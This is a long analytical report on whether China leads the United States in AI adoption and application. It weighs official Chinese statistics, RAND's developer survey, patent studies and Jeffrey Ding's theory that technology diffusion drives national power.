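Vice-minister Xin Guobin was more optimistic in August, telling Xinhua that AI had entered every stage, from design and production to quality inspection and maintenance. The two statements are compatible if AI is present at every stage somewhere in Chinese industry but rare in the middle of the process. Zhang's statement is more useful for judging economic effects, because most of a manufacturer's spending on materials, energy and machines goes to production.

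The official figure for large models supports this more cautious view. According to the Economic Daily, only 10.6% of larger manufacturers have used such models to change how they do business. If just over 30% use AI of some kind, about two-thirds of these users must rely on something else, presumably older techniques such as cameras that spot defects. Older AI can be very valuable in a factory, but readers who take "AI" to mean models like those behind ChatGPT will overestimate its presence in Chinese manufacturing about threefold.

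Use by individuals may also be shallow. The People's Daily reports more than 20 million visits a month to AI office agents, or about three for every hundred of the country's 700 million generative AI users. This suggests that handing whole office tasks to an agent is still unusual, but it is only weak evidence of shallow use overall, because people also use AI for work in other ways, including ordinary chatbots.

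Shallow use of AI is also common outside China. Xinhua reported in June that, according to McKinsey, only about 20% of industrial companies worldwide use AI at scale in their core business. A board member of the European IT company Adesso blamed incompatible equipment. Many factories run machines and computer systems of different ages that use different data formats, and an AI system that cannot read from all of them tends to remain a pilot project. The chief product officer of AVEVA, which sells industrial software, said that industrial AI had still largely failed to deliver its promised efficiency gains worldwide.

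The McKinsey figure is reported only as a global average, without separate rates for China, the United States or South Korea. Separate rates would be a good basis for comparing the countries, because the measure defines use strictly and covers core operations.

### Effects on output and cost

Figures on results are scarcer than figures on use, and most come from single companies. Xinhua's *中国加速推进人工智能全方位赋能千行百业* (2026) describes a Qingdao metal company that makes washing machine front panels. An AI agent that writes programs for its machine tools has cut a week from developing new orders and reduced defects, and the company saves more than 3 million yuan (about $430,000) a year. At Mount Tai, the local grid company uses AI to examine drone photographs of power lines. It says inspections are now six times as efficient and the system has found 31 hazards this year.

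Both results are plausible, and both involve core operations. But the companies reported the results themselves, and the article does not give the cost of either system or compare the companies with similar ones that lack AI. State media also have little reason to visit factories where AI failed. Some other impressive numbers are forecasts, such as the expectation of a joint venture between the AI company 01.AI and the agricultural group CP that it will raise automation on egg farms from 20% to 40%.

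National statistics have a different weakness, which is that they measure output, investment and exports in digital industries rather than the use of AI. In October, CCTV listed several ways in which the statistics bureau said AI Plus had helped the economy. Makers of digital products contributed more than a third of the growth in output of larger industrial firms in the first three quarters of 2026. Output of information and software services rose by 10.4%, investment in making electronic circuits by 58.7% and exports of electronic components by 70%.

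Nearly all of these numbers, like the Five-Year Plan's target for the digital economy, describe industries that supply digital goods. An electronic component sold to a data centre abroad raises Chinese exports without any Chinese firm using AI. The size of China's core AI industry is also a measure of supply. It passed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 after growing by about 40%, according to the Economic Daily.

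Measuring the gains from adoption would require comparing costs, defects and output per worker over several years at similar factories with and without AI. None of the official Chinese figures comes from such a comparison. The People's Daily count of scenarios does not show how widely factories use them. According to 第一财经, the NDRC promised in November to draw up a guide to classifying scenarios, which would at least make such counts more consistent.

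### Which claims of leadership the data support

Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC says that China leads the world in the speed of AI's development and the scale of its application, a claim that the People's Daily uses as a heading. The data support part of the claim about scale. China very probably has more AI users than the United States, with 2.6 times as many even by Microsoft's low estimate. This lead comes from China's much larger population. China's official number of users nearly tripled in 18 months, but there is no American series with the same definition to compare that growth with.

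The claim that AI has spread more widely through the Chinese economy than the American one is much weaker. Only the SAS survey supports it, and that survey is from 2024 and counts any use. The 80% figure for key industries cannot support it because nobody has calculated an American equivalent. CSIS considers it unclear whether China has any advantage in diffusion, and the official figures published since its assessment do not settle the question.

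An American lead is equally hard to establish. Microsoft's figures show higher adoption per person in the United States than in China, but they probably undercount Chinese users and do not cover firms. CSIS also notes that a growing number of American companies run Chinese open-weight models. This use counts as American adoption, although it also depends on Chinese developers.

These figures are not enough to rank South Korea, or even to place it in the top three. No country can yet show that it leads in depth of use, which probably matters most for productivity.

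## Whether the contrast holds

The slogan "China applies, America invents" is about each country's aims as well as its results. Adoption rates are too inconsistent to test it, but the evidence is better on what the two governments want and what each country's AI developers build.

### The case for the contrast

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution's China centre, made the strongest case for the contrast on 16 April 2026, in testimony to the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Chan (2026) said that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology and are not trying to achieve AGI. Chan traced this aim from the 2017 national AI plan to AI Plus.

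In Chan's account, China is racing to make models more efficient, get people to use them, and build AI into machines, all at the same time. American companies have far more chips and capital, which would give them the decisive advantage if only compute and AGI mattered.

Records from China's AI regulators partly support the contrast. Since 2023, developers have had to file every public-facing generative AI model with the authorities before launch. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 of these filings and rejected the common view that the government is backing a sprint towards AGI. The filings are better evidence of what companies offer the public than of what their laboratories are working towards.

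Chan's testimony supports a difference in government aims but not the slogan. Chan credits Chinese laboratories with genuine innovations, such as a DeepSeek method that reduces the computing and memory a model needs to process long texts. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, has adopted it. Chan also regards two American systems, from Waymo and Tesla, as the world leaders in self-driving technology, a highly applied use of AI.

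Broader measures of invention are also mixed. According to Quartz, Stanford's AI Index counted 50 notable American models in 2025 and 30 Chinese ones, but China led the world in AI publications, citations and patent grants.

### AGI in the Plan and in company aims

The 15th Five-Year Plan has a clause on exploring paths to "general AI", which seems to contradict Chan. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, is also the usual translation of AGI, so English readers depend on the translator's judgement. Luong distinguishes the two ideas, taking Chinese "general AI" to mean systems with broad abilities that serve development goals such as higher factory productivity, often through models adapted to one industry. The clause fits within AI Plus on Luong's reading, but if the term means AGI, the clause is an instruction to the state to look for a route to it.

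The wording does not settle the matter. The clause uses "explore", one of the soft verbs that Triolo found throughout the Plan's AI passages, and none of the headline indicators concerns general AI. But the clause still goes further than the American AI Action Plan, whose recommendations do not mention AGI. Comparing mentions of the term would therefore suggest that China is the country pursuing AGI, which is a good reason not to rely on mentions.

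Chinese companies are more explicit about AGI. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk of trying to achieve it, and Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years.

Officials and companies can differ on this because they answer to different people. A provincial official needs growth, jobs and finished projects within a few years, and work on AGI can't be relied on to produce these on schedule. The founder of an AI laboratory has to attract researchers and investors, many of whom want to work on or own something much bigger than a chatbot business. Investors in Chinese AI are paying for more than current sales. 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) reports estimates by Rhodium Group, a research firm, that valuations were about 163 times annualised recurring revenue for DeepSeek and 50 times for Moonshot AI, compared with 34 times for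 OpenAI and 21 times for Anthropic.

The two aims also rarely conflict. If Alibaba trains a stronger general model because it wants AGI, a steelmaker can adapt that model to schedule its furnaces, which is what the industry ministry wants. Officials would have to choose between the aims only if chips were so scarce that a large training run took computing capacity away from hospitals and factories.

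The United States has a similar division, so on this point each country's companies differ from their own government at least as much as the two governments differ from each other.

CSET's *China's Embodied AI*, a December 2025 report by William Hannas and three colleagues, presents a more serious challenge to Chan. "Embodied AI" is the Chinese term for physical AI, and Hannas and colleagues argue that China is developing it both to make money and as a route to AGI. Many American and European scientists consider large language models the most promising route, despite known weaknesses in abstraction and reasoning. According to CSET, there is wider support in China for the idea that intelligence develops when a body and brain interact with a real or simulated environment. A robot that drops a cup and tries again might learn something about objects that it would not learn from text alone.

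If CSET is right, the contrast between applying AI and pursuing AGI does not hold, because factory robots serve both purposes. As evidence of official backing, CSET cites national and local policies that have led to large embodied AI centres in coastal cities, linked to top universities and technology firms. But a government that wanted only better factory robots would probably build the same centres. Public funding for research on learning machines with no foreseeable industrial use would be stronger evidence of an AGI policy.

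Chan and CSET could both be right if officials want productive factories while many of the scientists they fund want AGI. China's industrial policy would then give it a second route to AGI, whether or not its leaders had planned one.

### RAND's survey of 1,181 developers

The American research organisation RAND published the most systematic comparison, *AI Development in the United States and China*, on 17 August 2026. In the introduction, part of which Zhou (2026) reproduces in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, RAND explains that many claims about the two industries are based on a few famous developers and on national plans, which may not match what most companies do. RAND wanted to check the worry that American companies had invested too much in large language models and would be badly placed to reach AGI first if those models stopped improving.

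Two Chinese publications give the method and results in more detail: 文化纵横's *美智库* (2026), an abridged translation with editors' comments, and 虎嗅网's *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* (2026).

RAND began with 26,629 candidates, found through a database of people's careers, research papers, patents and lists of AI companies. To stay in the sample, a candidate had to be a for-profit company headquartered in the United States or China and develop, train or release AI itself. The researchers excluded companies that only installed other people's models or supplied data and computing. They also wanted direct evidence, such as a named model, a technical paper or an established research department. A language model did much of the screening, under instructions to reject any company if the model's own justification used words like "possibly" or "seems". This left 743 American and 438 Chinese companies.

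Search agents, running mainly on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then looked up each company's products, customers and methods. Categories can overlap, because a company may serve several sectors or sell several kinds of product.

| Share of AI developers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Build foundation models | 19% | 19% |
| Sell applied AI products | about 90% | about 75% |
| Develop AI mainly for in-house use | about 10% | about 16% |
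| Make only software | 61% | 26% |
| Make humanoid robots | 2% | 12% |
| Make autonomous vehicles | 7% | 14% |
| Work in manufacturing | 15% | 30% |
| Work in transport | 15% | 26% |
| Work in energy | 6% | 12% |
| Work in health care and life sciences | 28% | 17% |
| Work in scientific research | 10% | 5% |
| Work in cybersecurity | 7% | 3% |
| Belong to a diversified corporate group | 28.8% | 56.6% |
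| Have shares listed on a stock exchange | 13.6% | 33.8% |

A foundation model is a large general model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The equal shares in the first row count against the slogan because they suggest that American AI companies are no more likely than Chinese ones to build such models. In RAND's sample, however, 19% comes to about 141 American companies and 83 Chinese ones.

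The second row also fits the slogan poorly. A larger share of American than Chinese developers sell applied products, partly because Chinese developers more often work for their own parent company. 虎嗅网 gives the AI teams of electricity grids, telecommunications operators, carmakers and appliance groups as examples. American AI developers are more often independent start-ups looking for customers.

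Chinese and American developers differ most clearly in where they apply AI. Chinese developers are about twice as likely as American ones to work in manufacturing or energy, and six times as likely to make humanoid robots. American developers also apply AI, mostly in fields where the product is information, and they work more in medicine, research and computer security.

In both the United States and China, 19% of developers use reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward. American companies mostly use it to make language models give answers that people prefer, while Chinese companies mostly use it to control robots, vehicles and production lines.

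RAND found little sign of the technical imbalance that had worried Washington. About 28% of the American companies and 27% of the Chinese ones use the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and the shares for other designs are also close. According to 虎嗅网, RAND concluded that China's broader work on robots gives it a hedge, which the United States lacks, in case stronger AI turns out to need learning in the physical world. If it does not, China will have spent heavily on a hedge it did not need.

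### What a count of firms cannot show

RAND counts OpenAI and a small maker of medical transcription software equally, as one company each, so the count shows how common an activity is among developers, but not how much they spend on it or how well they do it. If ten laboratories had most of the chips, they could put the United States far ahead in frontier models without changing the 19%.

RAND's results also cannot show which economy uses more AI, because the study's selection rule includes only companies that make it. The rule excludes steel mills that install a supplier's fault detector, for example, and hospitals that buy a diagnostic tool. It also excludes universities and government institutes, which probably matters more for China, where they do a large part of the research.

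RAND also could not establish the model design for 56% of the American companies and 68% of the Chinese ones, so its finding that the two countries use similar designs rests on a minority of the sample. It could not establish the learning methods for 35% and 60%, respectively. The researchers relied mainly on English-language sources, and many state-owned Chinese companies disclose little about their AI. 文化纵横 notes that RAND's Chinese counts are therefore minimums. The direction of the error is uncertain. More complete records on grid operators and banks would probably raise the Chinese share of in-house AI, but humanoid robot makers, which seek publicity, may already be overrepresented.

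The researchers checked the agents' answers by having people assess 25 randomly chosen companies without seeing those answers, and kept only categories in which the people and the agents agreed more than 90% of the time. That threshold allows at most two mismatches per category, but with so few companies, the true error rate could be considerably higher than in the sample. This uncertainty matters little for a gap as wide as 61% to 26%, but more for one like 7% to 3%.

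RAND collected its data in January and February 2026, before China adopted the Plan, so the differences it found cannot be effects of the Plan. Earlier policies may have contributed to them.

### What patents add

Patent data offer a different view because they include universities and state institutes. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, April 2026) compares American patents granted from 1976 to 2023 with Chinese patents granted from 2010 to 2023. Neither country's patent office officially labels AI patents. US government researchers had built a classifier to find them, but Fang and colleagues calculate that it missed more than 60% of true AI patents and that most of the patents it flagged were not about AI.

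The economists trained a language model on hand-labelled American patents to identify AI patents more accurately. On test examples, 97% of the patents it flagged were about AI, and it found 91% of the AI patents. It identified 876,668 American AI patents and 651,630 Chinese ones. The economists had no hand-labelled Chinese patents to test it on, so they checked the Chinese results indirectly. The Chinese patents it selected cited American AI patents more often than they cited other American patents, and used technical vocabulary similar to that of the American AI patents.

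AI patents in China and the United States cover a broadly similar mix of subjects, with planning, computer vision and hardware the largest fields in both countries. Patenting in language processing grew earlier in the United States and took off in China only after 2020. China has also passed the United States in AI patents per year. It would not have this record if it only applied other people's inventions, even if many of the patents are for minor improvements.

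AI development is organised very differently in the United States and China. In the United States, a few large companies, including IBM, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, dominate nearly every field, and activity remains in the same few places. In China, universities and state-owned companies patent alongside Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, especially in hardware and applied fields, and activity has spread quickly to new cities. Chinese private companies cite the patents of universities and state bodies more often than those of other private companies, while American university patents are cited mostly by other academic institutions.

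The study's best support for the slogan comes from patent citations between the two countries. Chinese AI inventors draw heavily on recent American work, while American inventors cite Chinese patents more outside the core fields of AI. Fang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that China still depends on American frontier knowledge. But the data end in 2023, before DeepSeek became known abroad, and they miss any model design that a company publishes or keeps secret instead of patenting.

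### Choice, scarce chips or industrial structure

China's government does emphasise application, and its developers do work more on machines and factories, but neither fact alone explains the other. Chan and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* both attribute the developers' focus to Beijing's priorities and the shortage of compute and capital. A third possible cause is that China has so many factories to build AI for.

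The dates support the view that officials chose this emphasis. Internet Plus and the 2017 AI plan both came at least five years before the American controls on advanced AI chips, so a chip shortage cannot have caused them. Officials also have a plausible motive for keeping this emphasis. CSIS describes a Chinese belief that narrower investments and fierce competition will spread productivity gains through the economy without the risk of a bubble.

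Official preference has only limited influence on what companies build, though. 虎嗅网 points out that Chinese plans have also promoted brain-inspired computing and alternatives to the transformer, yet RAND found no more of this among Chinese companies than American ones. If plans were decisive, the unusual designs should have appeared as well as the robots. This is a good argument, but it is weaker because RAND did not know which design two-thirds of the Chinese companies used.

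Scarcity explains the behaviour of Chinese model laboratories well. They rely heavily on designs that activate only part of a model for each word, and on storing a model's numbers with less precision to save memory. Moonshot AI built one of its Kimi models to run at four bits per number. American laboratories use these methods too, but Chan says efficiency is much more central for Chinese ones, "largely out of necessity".

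China is short of capital as well as chips. Rhodium estimates that Chinese companies will invest about $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, compared with about $800 billion for American data centres. The usual private investment figures exaggerate the shortage because they leave out government funds, which have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000, according to Quartz.

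It is less clear that a chip shortage pushes a country towards applications. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users also needs many chips, so a shortage can limit use as much as training. Scarcity explains cheap, efficient models better than it explains a carmaker's decision to develop its own driving software.

Beijing's investments suggest that it does not accept the constraint. By Rhodium's count, state-backed investors supply about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026, but 47% of the investment in chips and servers. Banks, most of them state-owned, supply another 14%. Beijing would have less reason to spend so heavily on making its own chips if it were content to apply existing technology, although applications need chips too.

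Industrial structure is the best explanation for the sectors in RAND's survey. 虎嗅网 argues that companies use AI where it saves the most, which is on the time of expensive doctors and security analysts in the United States and on production lines, vehicle fleets and power grids in China. This is the Chinese commentators' interpretation, not a RAND finding, but it fits the corporate parents, since a developer inside a car company works on cars. It also fits the companies' ages. The median founding year was 2014 in China and 2016 in the United States, so many of the Chinese firms existed before both AI Plus and the chip controls. However, the founding dates do not show when each company took up AI, which could have been long after it was founded.

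Other sources also attribute much of the difference to industry. Hugging Face's *China's AI Policies* finds that the two countries have comparable ambitions but took different paths because of their industrial structures and regulations. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* points to China's protected home market and vast production capacity. Large demand lets Chinese companies cut costs and pay for research, which makes industrial products attractive without any instruction from Beijing.

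However, the Chinese state built much of this industrial structure. It owns the grid and the telecommunications operators, and it subsidised electric cars for years. China's industrial structure in 2026 therefore partly reflects policy choices made long before AI Plus.

The explanations predict different behavior, and one way to test them is to look at how Chinese laboratories spend their new funding. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025 and 179 billion in the first eight months of 2026, including share offerings. If shortage held them back, they should try much larger training runs as soon as they can get the chips. If they spend the money on products for particular industries instead, shortage was not the main cause of their restraint.

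Washington's looser rules now permit China a larger supply of foreign chips, and how officials used it would also help show why they emphasise applications. Officials who prefer applications would steer the new capacity towards factories and public services. If they let laboratories use it to train bigger models instead, much of the present emphasis is probably a response to the chip shortage.

The simplest way to check whether industrial structure explains the contrast is to compare each sector's share of AI developers with its share of the economy. Manufacturing is a much larger part of China's economy than of America's, so a Chinese share of developers twice the American one may only reflect the sector's size. South Korea would be an even better comparison because it also has a large manufacturing sector and big diversified groups, but its companies can buy American chips. If RAND's method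 found that Korean developers also cluster in factories and vehicles, the pattern could be explained without Beijing's plans or the chip controls.

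## The argument that wide use decides the competition

China's emphasis on applications gives it an advantage only if using AI widely matters more than building the best models. Many analysts believe that it does, for these reasons:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology.
2. General-purpose technologies raise a country's power mainly through wide use.
3. Wide use depends more on skills and institutions than on invention.
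4. Good models soon become available to countries that did not build them.
5. Therefore, the country that applies AI most widely gains most.

The argument comes mainly from the work of Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. He thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy, so the argument does not necessarily favor China.

### Ding's theory

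Ding set out his theory in the 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Scholars had often explained a country's rise by its control of a "leading sector", a new and fast-growing industry such as cotton textiles or chemicals. Ding argues that general-purpose technologies matter more, and that the country that spreads one through the most industries gains the most from it. He told Kuo (2025) in the podcast interview *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* that brilliant Silicon Valleys matter less than the channels between them and places like Iowa City, the Midwestern town where he grew up.

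In Ding's theory, those channels are mainly education and training that produce many engineers able to apply the technology. He calls this "skill infrastructure", and its form changes over time. In Britain's industrial revolution, mechanics' institutes gave evening lectures, and in the computer age, universities created computer science degrees.

The American case comes from the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, when the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this largely to machine tools. A theory based on leading sectors would predict that Germany gained the most from the period's new technologies, because it led the world in chemistry and its companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes.

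Machine tools cut and shape metal. Accurate lathes and milling machines let a factory make parts so alike that any of them fits any copy of the product, and workers no longer have to file each part by hand. American gunmakers developed this method in the first half of the nineteenth century. It spread because different industries needed the same few operations, such as turning, drilling and milling. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, whom Ding names among his influences, described how toolmakers solved a problem for one industry and then sold the solution to others. In the early 1860s, for example, a Rhode Island firm designed a milling machine to cut the grooves in drills for making musket parts. Makers of sewing machines and many other products later used the same design.

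Each factory also needed people who could choose the tools, plan the order of operations and keep the machines accurate. In 1862 Congress granted land to the states to fund colleges that taught agriculture and "the mechanic arts". These colleges and new technical institutes trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, and a national engineering society, founded in 1880, helped spread common standards. Germany had excellent scientists and technical schools, but on Ding's account they did not give it the lead in productivity across the economy. Even in chemistry, the United States gained more by using basic processes in many industries than Germany did through its discoveries.

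The case shows that a country can overtake a stronger inventor. It is less clear how much of the American success came from engineering education, because the United States also had a huge home market, abundant resources and mass immigration. Ding also studies Britain's earlier rise and Japan's failure to overtake the United States, and he uses data from many countries to test whether software skills were associated with wider use of computers.

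### Current advocates

Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, made a version of the argument to a wider audience in October 2025. Froman (2025) asked how anyone would know when AGI had arrived, and whether it would matter if one country got there six months before the other. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, had estimated that China was only three to six months behind. Froman also asked whether the United States was "racing toward the wrong finish line" while China ran on a different course.

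Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the researcher Selina Xu argue that AGI has distracted American technology companies while China concentrates on near-term uses. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, and Kevin Frazier, an editor at Lawfare, want the United States to move closer to China's approach, according to CSIS. The German Marshall Fund wants Washington and European governments to make the spread of technology a strategic priority at home and abroad.

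Ding agrees with much of this. In an interview republished as the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), he contrasts a "diffusion marathon", which lasts decades and has no obvious finish line, with an "innovation sprint" towards AGI. He thinks the United States should prepare for the marathon. He gives the American AI Action Plan some credit for naming slow adoption as the bottleneck, but believes the Trump administration has done far more harm than good to the country's ability to spread AI. For example, he has criticised policies that keep out Chinese students, because many of those students would become AI engineers in America.

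Ding and Schmidt both accept that wide use decides the competition, but they disagree about China's abilities and therefore about who is ahead. In 2020 Schmidt co-wrote a Harvard report on whether China was overtaking the United States in AI. Ding later said the report exaggerated China's capacity to spread AI because it relied on the sheer number of Chinese computer science graduates.

### A formula for the gain

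A simple formula separates the effect of better models from the effect of wider use:

gain = s × a × c

Here s is the share of an economy's costs in tasks that AI can do, a is the share of those tasks where people use it, and c is the average cost saving where they do. Suppose a country spends $100 billion a year on production. If s is 0.2, tasks that AI can do account for $20 billion. If a is 0.6, firms use AI for tasks worth $12 billion. If c is 0.2, they save $2.4 billion, or 2.4% of all costs.

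The formula comes from growth accounting, the branch of economics that divides growth into the contributions of labour, capital and productivity. In 1978 Charles Hulten showed that a small productivity improvement in one part of an economy raises overall productivity by the size of the improvement times that part's weight. Daron Acemoglu applied this result to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, that firms would find it profitable in about 23% of those within ten years, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%. Multiplying the three gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.66% over the decade. Acemoglu took the savings from experiments with models that are now several generations old, so his inputs are out of date, but the method still works with new ones.

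The table compares two invented countries. One uses AI widely, and the other has better models but uses them less.

| Country | s | a | c | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide user | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.4% |
| Model leader | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.7% |
| Wide user with the better models | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.4% |
| Model leader with wide use | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.4% |

The model leader starts slightly ahead even though it uses AI in half as large a share of the possible tasks. Better models increase the number of tasks AI can do and save more on each. Together, these two effects multiply the gain by 2.25 in this example, while doubling use multiplies it by 2.

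Each country can reach 5.4% by copying what the other does well, and the one whose task is easier will get there first. The argument for wide use assumes that this is the wide user, because good models spread within months while new working habits take decades. If instead the best models stay out of reach and firms can learn to use AI quickly, the model leader will get there first.

The wide user would probably not reach 5.4% as soon as it got the better models. It already uses AI for tasks that make up 12% of its costs. The new models can also do tasks that make up another 10%, but no firm has yet applied AI to them. If the saving rises to 0.3 on existing uses only, the gain is 0.12 × 0.3, or 3.6%. To reach 5.4%, the wide user's firms have to extend AI to the new tasks, which they may do faster than firms elsewhere because they have had more practice.

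An advantage in use can also be temporary. While the model leader stays at 2.7% and the wide user at 5.4%, the wide user saves an extra 2.7% of its costs every year. Once both reach 5.4%, neither has a cost advantage, although the wide user keeps whatever it built with the earlier savings.

The formula leaves out the cost of installing AI and training staff, and new products such as a drug that nobody could have designed without AI. It also treats use and model quality as independent, but better models can increase a as well as s and c, because a firm that rejects a model for making too many mistakes may adopt a more reliable one. Nobody has measured a for China or the United States, because the published adoption rates count firms, people or devices, not the cost of the tasks involved.

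### AI as a general-purpose technology

The argument's most basic and safest premise is that AI is a general-purpose technology. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a journal roundtable on the book, lists three features of such a technology: it keeps improving, it has many uses, and it works together with other technical advances. AI has all three, and developers already sell it to factories, hospitals, banks and laboratories.

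Daniel Drezner of Tufts University objects that people can reliably identify such technologies only in hindsight. If green energy turned out to matter more than AI, a country would need different skills and institutions. Ding replies that researchers can look for early signs. One method is to find all the patents that use a technology's vocabulary and count how many technical fields they belong to.

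AI may not spread at the same speed as earlier technologies. Ding told the South China Morning Post that electricity raised American productivity only four decades after the first dynamo, because engineers first had to develop supporting inventions such as the steam turbine. CSIS reports that Microsoft calls AI the fastest-spreading general-purpose technology in history, ahead of the smartphone, radio and the internet. But Microsoft is counting users, and people can use a chatbot without changing how their employer works, just as early households used electric light without raising factory output.

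Drezner also points out that a long delay leaves governments with little reason to act. If a policy takes 30 years to bring benefits, the politicians who bear its burden will have left office by then. Ding mentions the training programmes in the American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 as the right kind of long-term investment, if the government carries them out in full. He adds that leaders can at least avoid doing damage.

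### From wide use to national power

The Soviet Union is the clearest example of a country that invented well and gained little from it. By 1970 it spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country, and American officials worried that it was producing about twice as many science doctorates as the United States. Ding's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024) cites a comparison of countries across nine areas of technology, in which the Soviet Union ranked best at introducing innovations and worst at spreading them through the economy. The CIA concluded in 1969 that every major Soviet industry used technology that was on average behind that of the United States and Western Europe. Within a few years, Soviet productivity growth had slowed sharply.

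This example supports the premise, but central planning damaged the Soviet economy in many ways, and slow adoption may have been a symptom of deeper problems. Managers who had to meet monthly output quotas had good reason not to stop production to install new equipment. Ding also cites statistical evidence that doesn't depend on the Soviet case. One study found that measures of how widely people shared information about new products and methods predicted later productivity better than research spending and patenting did.

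David Kang of the University of Southern California questions Ding's account of Japan. Ding argues that Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s but fell short because computers spread more widely in the American economy. Kang thinks Japan was too small, and that political complacency later did more harm than any shortage of computers. China has four times the American population, so by Kang's reasoning it could match the size of the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Size also matters in the formula, because a 2% saving is worth twice as much in an economy twice as large.

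Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size, since a country with many people must spend heavily on their welfare and on internal security. He notes that in the early 1990s Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of America's, with output per person at about 85% of the American level. In 2025 China's economy was about 65% of the size of America's and much further behind in efficiency. Japan's challenge was therefore serious, and population alone does not explain why it failed. Kang is still right that China could match American output without matching American productivity.

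Ding also limits his theory to power that comes from long-run economic growth. He told a congressional commission in 2023 that invention may deserve more attention in matters of prestige, control over supply chains and military power. This is a large exception in a debate about AI, because many American officials who want to win the sprint care most about its military results. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, spoke of AGI with "God-like powers". If a model gave its owner a decisive military advantage, evidence about factory productivity would not help a government decide how to respond.

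### Skills, cloud services and software in China

Ding applied his theory to China in that testimony, *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (2023), and at greater length in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024). Using the Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries, he separated indicators of invention, such as research spending by top firms, from indicators of diffusion, such as links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's world ranks within each group. The table gives his results and two other measures he uses; lower ranks are better.

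| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank for innovation, 2020 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average rank for diffusion, 2020 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| Rank for access to and use of digital technology, 2017 | 83 | 16 |
| Universities that meet Ding's minimum standard for AI teaching, 2020–21 | 29 | 159 |

China was close to the United States in invention but far behind in diffusion, a gap that Ding calls a "diffusion deficit". He accepts that China built high-speed rail and spread mobile payments quickly, but considers these exceptions. Chinese businesses were slow to adopt cloud computing, industrial software, smart sensors and robots.

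This evidence is now old, and some of it is indirect. A university met Ding's standard if it employed one researcher with one paper at a leading AI conference, which is a poor measure of how well it taught ordinary engineers. Robots no longer fit his list. According to CSIS, Chinese factories had about 2 million in 2024, more than five times as many as American factories, though China also has far more factory workers. Kang adds an older counterexample from Ding's own book, which attributes 78% of China's growth from 1978 to 2007 to higher productivity. China could hardly have achieved that without absorbing a lot of technology.

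Cloud computing and business software remain the most convincing obstacles to wide use of AI in China. A company that keeps its records with a cloud provider can often add an AI model through the same provider, and can rent more capacity if the trial succeeds. A company with its own servers may have to buy chips, hire specialists and repeat the work at every site. China's low rate of cloud use, described earlier, therefore makes each new application more expensive, and CSIS expects it to complicate large-scale upgrades. The United States has an advantage here because Google, Microsoft and Amazon together hold more than half of the world cloud infrastructure market.

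Software matters for a similar reason. An AI agent that reorders spare parts needs a system that records what is in stock and accepts an order. If the storeroom keeps its records on paper, the firm has to buy and install that system first. Firms that have spent little on software therefore face a larger bill before AI saves them anything. Low wages may also hold back this spending, because software that replaces an hour of clerical work saves less where clerks earn less. Both a and c in the formula would be lower.

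Some of these firms might skip a stage, as Chinese shoppers did when they went from cash to mobile payments without widely using credit cards. Economists call this an advantage of backwardness, and Ding accepts that it sometimes helps latecomers. A firm with no old software to replace could buy a system designed around AI, but it would still need accurate records and staff who trust the results.

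In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan doubts that AI Plus can repeat the success of Internet Plus. Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment and watched the earlier campaign as a journalist in China. A restaurant could join an ordering app and start taking payments in an afternoon, but putting AI into a factory's production process requires skilled staff or a specialised supplier. State-owned companies, which Beijing can mobilise most easily, are not known for technical talent or speed.

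Sheehan was also concerned about a shortage of money. Government revenue had fallen from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025, so local governments had less to spend on trials and subsidies. Private investment in Chinese AI companies had dropped from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Investors have since returned to the companies that build general models, but Sheehan was worried about the small firms that adapt AI to particular industries. The shortage of public money also affects regions unequally. In Sheehan's more hopeful scenario, rich places such as Shanghai and Guangdong work out which uses of AI are profitable, and private companies then spread them to the rest of the country.

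Rapid diffusion could also create opposition. Singer, in *How China’s AI diffusion plan could backfire*, expects it to bring both growth and social unrest. Taxi drivers in Wuhan have already protested against Baidu's driverless cars. Drezner criticises Ding's theory for leaving out this kind of politics, since workers who expect to lose from a technology can slow its spread. A government that fears unrest may then restrain the programme it is promoting.

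In more recent assessments, China still has no clear lead. In October 2026, Martin Chorzempa discussed in the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* why China may be less far ahead in adoption than many people assume. He distinguishes the race for the strongest models from the races for diffusion at home and abroad, and a country could win one of these and lose the others.

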